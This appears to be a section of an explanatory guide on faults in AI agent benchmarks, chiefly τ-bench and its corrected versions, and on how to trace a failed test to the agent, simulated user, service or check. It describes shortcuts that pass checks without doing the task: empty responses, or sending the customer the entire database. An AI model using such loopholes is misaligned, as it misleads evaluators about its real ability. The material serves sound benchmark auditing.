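A grounded message can still spoil a test, for example by giving the booking reference before the agent asks for it. An invented fact counts as an error only the first time it appears, because later repetitions agree with the conversation so far. The simulated user is always cooperative and never changes its goal, so the results are weak evidence of how the agent would handle less patient customers. Comparisons with real people have found the same limit in other simulations.

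### Faults in the answer key

An agent can also pass without doing anything. On τ-bench, Zhu and colleagues tested an agent that returned only empty responses. It passed 6% of the retail tasks and 38% of the airline tasks, compared with 35% of the airline tasks for an agent based on GPT-4o. In the tasks it passed, such as a request to change a non-refundable ticket, the database should stay unchanged.

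An agent could pass another 2% of airline tasks and 3.6% of retail tasks by sending the customer the entire database, because these tasks require the reply to contain certain text from the database.

One remedy is to make a correct refusal leave a record, such as a support ticket stating the reason. A tester can also publish the score of a do-nothing agent for comparison, since a score of 45% is much less impressive if the do-nothing agent scores 38%.

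Zhu and colleagues set two conditions for a sound test. *Task validity* means an agent can solve the task if and only if it has the ability the task is meant to measure. *Outcome validity* means the check passes a run if and only if the agent solved the task. They assessed ten widely used agent benchmarks and found seven with flaws in task validity and seven with flaws in outcome validity.

#### Wrong answers in τ-bench

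*SABER* (Cuadron, Yu and colleagues, 2025) reviewed every airline and retail task in τ-bench by hand. In one retail task, the reference solution exchanged an item for the identical item, although the policy allows exchanges only for a different option. In an airline task, the reference solution gave a customer a $150 certificate for a delay, although the policy allows this only if the customer changes or cancels the booking, and he wanted to do neither. An agent that followed the policy would fail both tasks.

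Cuadron and colleagues estimate that such errors limited scores to about 70% in the airline domain and 92% in retail. They also found that 31 of the 50 airline instructions and 53 of the 115 retail instructions lacked necessary detail. In some tasks the simulated user asks to pay with "the credit card" but has two on file, and the check accepts only one.

They corrected the tasks and released them as τ-bench Verified. The table gives average success rates over three runs.

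| Model | Airline, original | Airline, corrected | Retail, original | Retail, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 45.3% | 78.9% | 77.1% | 81.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 51.3% | 72.1% | 73.3% | 82.3% |
| Qwen3-Thinking | 49.3% | 58.5% | 64.3% | 66.9% |

GPT-5 rose 34 points in the airline domain, going from last to first. With only 50 tasks, chance could explain the small differences between the original scores, but not a rise that large. Besides removing wrong answers, Cuadron and colleagues added detail to the customers' instructions, which may have contributed to the rise by making some tasks easier.

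Some of their corrections can't have changed any verdict. One removes unnecessary flight searches from a reference solution, but searches don't change the database, so an agent could already pass without them. The number of corrections is therefore not the number of tasks that gave wrong results.

Faulty tests can also make an improvement look more or less effective than it is. SABER is a safeguard that has the customer confirm each write action, reminds the agent of the relevant rules just before it acts, and trims old material from the conversation. It raised GPT-5's success rate by 17 points on the original airline tasks but by only 3 on the corrected ones. For Qwen3-Thinking, the gain was 14 points on the original tasks and 20 on the corrected ones.

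#### What later versions corrected

According to Cuadron and colleagues, τ²-bench left the faulty airline and retail tasks unchanged. τ³-bench corrected wrong expected actions, resolved ambiguous instructions and tightened the criteria for passing. Shi and colleagues credit many of these changes to outside audits, especially one by Amazon, and to contributions from the benchmark's users, including Anthropic.

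Princeton's *Benchmark* page for the cleaned airline tasks takes a simpler approach and drops the 24 tasks with known faults, keeping the other 26. The faults include wrong answers, vague instructions, and past dates that make the requested action impossible. Dropping tasks avoids arguments about how to repair them, but each remaining task is then worth almost four percentage points of the score.

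A score labelled "τ-bench airline" can therefore come from any of several different tests. Before comparing two scores, a reader has to find out which version produced each one.

### Finding the cause of a failed test

A failed kettle test has at least four possible causes:

| Cause | Example | How to investigate |
|---|---|---|
| The agent | The customer asks to cancel the kettle for her own address, and the agent cancels the other one | Read the trace, starting with the write actions |
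| The simulated user | It confirms the wrong order when the agent asks | Compare its messages with its instructions |
| The simulated service | `cancel_order` reports success but saves nothing | Execute the reference solution without an agent and inspect the records |
| The check | The expected database has the wrong order cancelled | Work out the right result from the policy, then try the check on runs with known errors |

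The easiest first test uses no language model. Zhu and colleagues recommend an automatic solver, a program that carries out a known solution. If it fails, the service or the check must be at fault, because no agent or simulated user took part. The tester can then submit runs that should fail, such as one that does nothing, or a correct run with one error added, as Abrich did with AppWorld.

A service can still have faults even if a solver passes. In the original code for τ-bench's banking domain, the UK AI Security Institute found that a tool for reporting discrepancies in interest payments silently failed to save its reports. Scores were unaffected because the same code builds both the expected database and the agent's. But with the report missing from both, comparing them could not show whether an agent had filed it. A tester would notice the fault by looking for the report itself.

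The software that runs the tests can cause failures too. Li and colleagues tested their software, ThinkingBox, by using it to run an established set of short coding tasks. For four older OpenAI models, the scores were consistent with the published ones. But GPT-3.5 Turbo failed two tasks because it called ThinkingBox's built-in reporting tool instead of returning its code. ThinkingBox also counts technical errors as failures, though these ended only 63 of the 9,157 audited conversations that had follow-up messages.

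Comparing several agents can expose a faulty task. Zhu and colleagues suggest investigating any easy task that agents consistently fail, since it may be impossible. Consistent success can also indicate a fault. In a cybersecurity benchmark, agents passed every trial of one kind of attack, which led Zhu and colleagues to discover a shortcut through the test network.

The same comparison can show that a task is possible to pass. Claude Opus 5 never passed 106 ThinkingBox tasks, but there were only 31 that Kimi-K3 never passed. Kimi-K3 therefore passed at least 75 of Claude's 106 tasks at least once, which makes a faulty test a less likely explanation for Claude's failures on those tasks.

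The agent's mistakes are harder to separate from the simulated user's, because each responds to the other. A tester can give the agent the customer's facts in writing at the start, as τ²-bench did with the phone repairs. If the agent then passes, the original problem arose in the conversation, but either side may have caused it. Someone still has to read the messages to see whether the simulated user gave a wrong answer or the agent asked a poor question.

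When the agent is the likely cause of a failure, it makes sense to check its write actions first. Cuadron and colleagues compared the number of writes and lookups in each run with a successful reference. For Claude Sonnet 4 on the airline tasks, each additional mismatch in the number of writes cut the odds of success by 96%, while each additional mismatch in lookups cut them by 19%. The comparison is partly circular, because τ-bench judges success by the database and only writes can change it. But writes made up only 14–18% of all steps, so starting with them saves a reviewer a lot of reading.

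Language models can help sort suspected faults. *Who Guards the Benchmarks?* (2026) describes an automated audit that distinguishes wrong reference answers from faults in the test environment. A model estimates the probability that each fault is real, and the audit labels the fault "confirmed" at 0.8 or above, "likely" from 0.55 and "possible" from 0.3. These labels help reviewers decide what to check first, but "confirmed" means only that the model's estimate was high. In the tests of AgentEval, people could not confirm 64 of the 150 faults on which two models had agreed.
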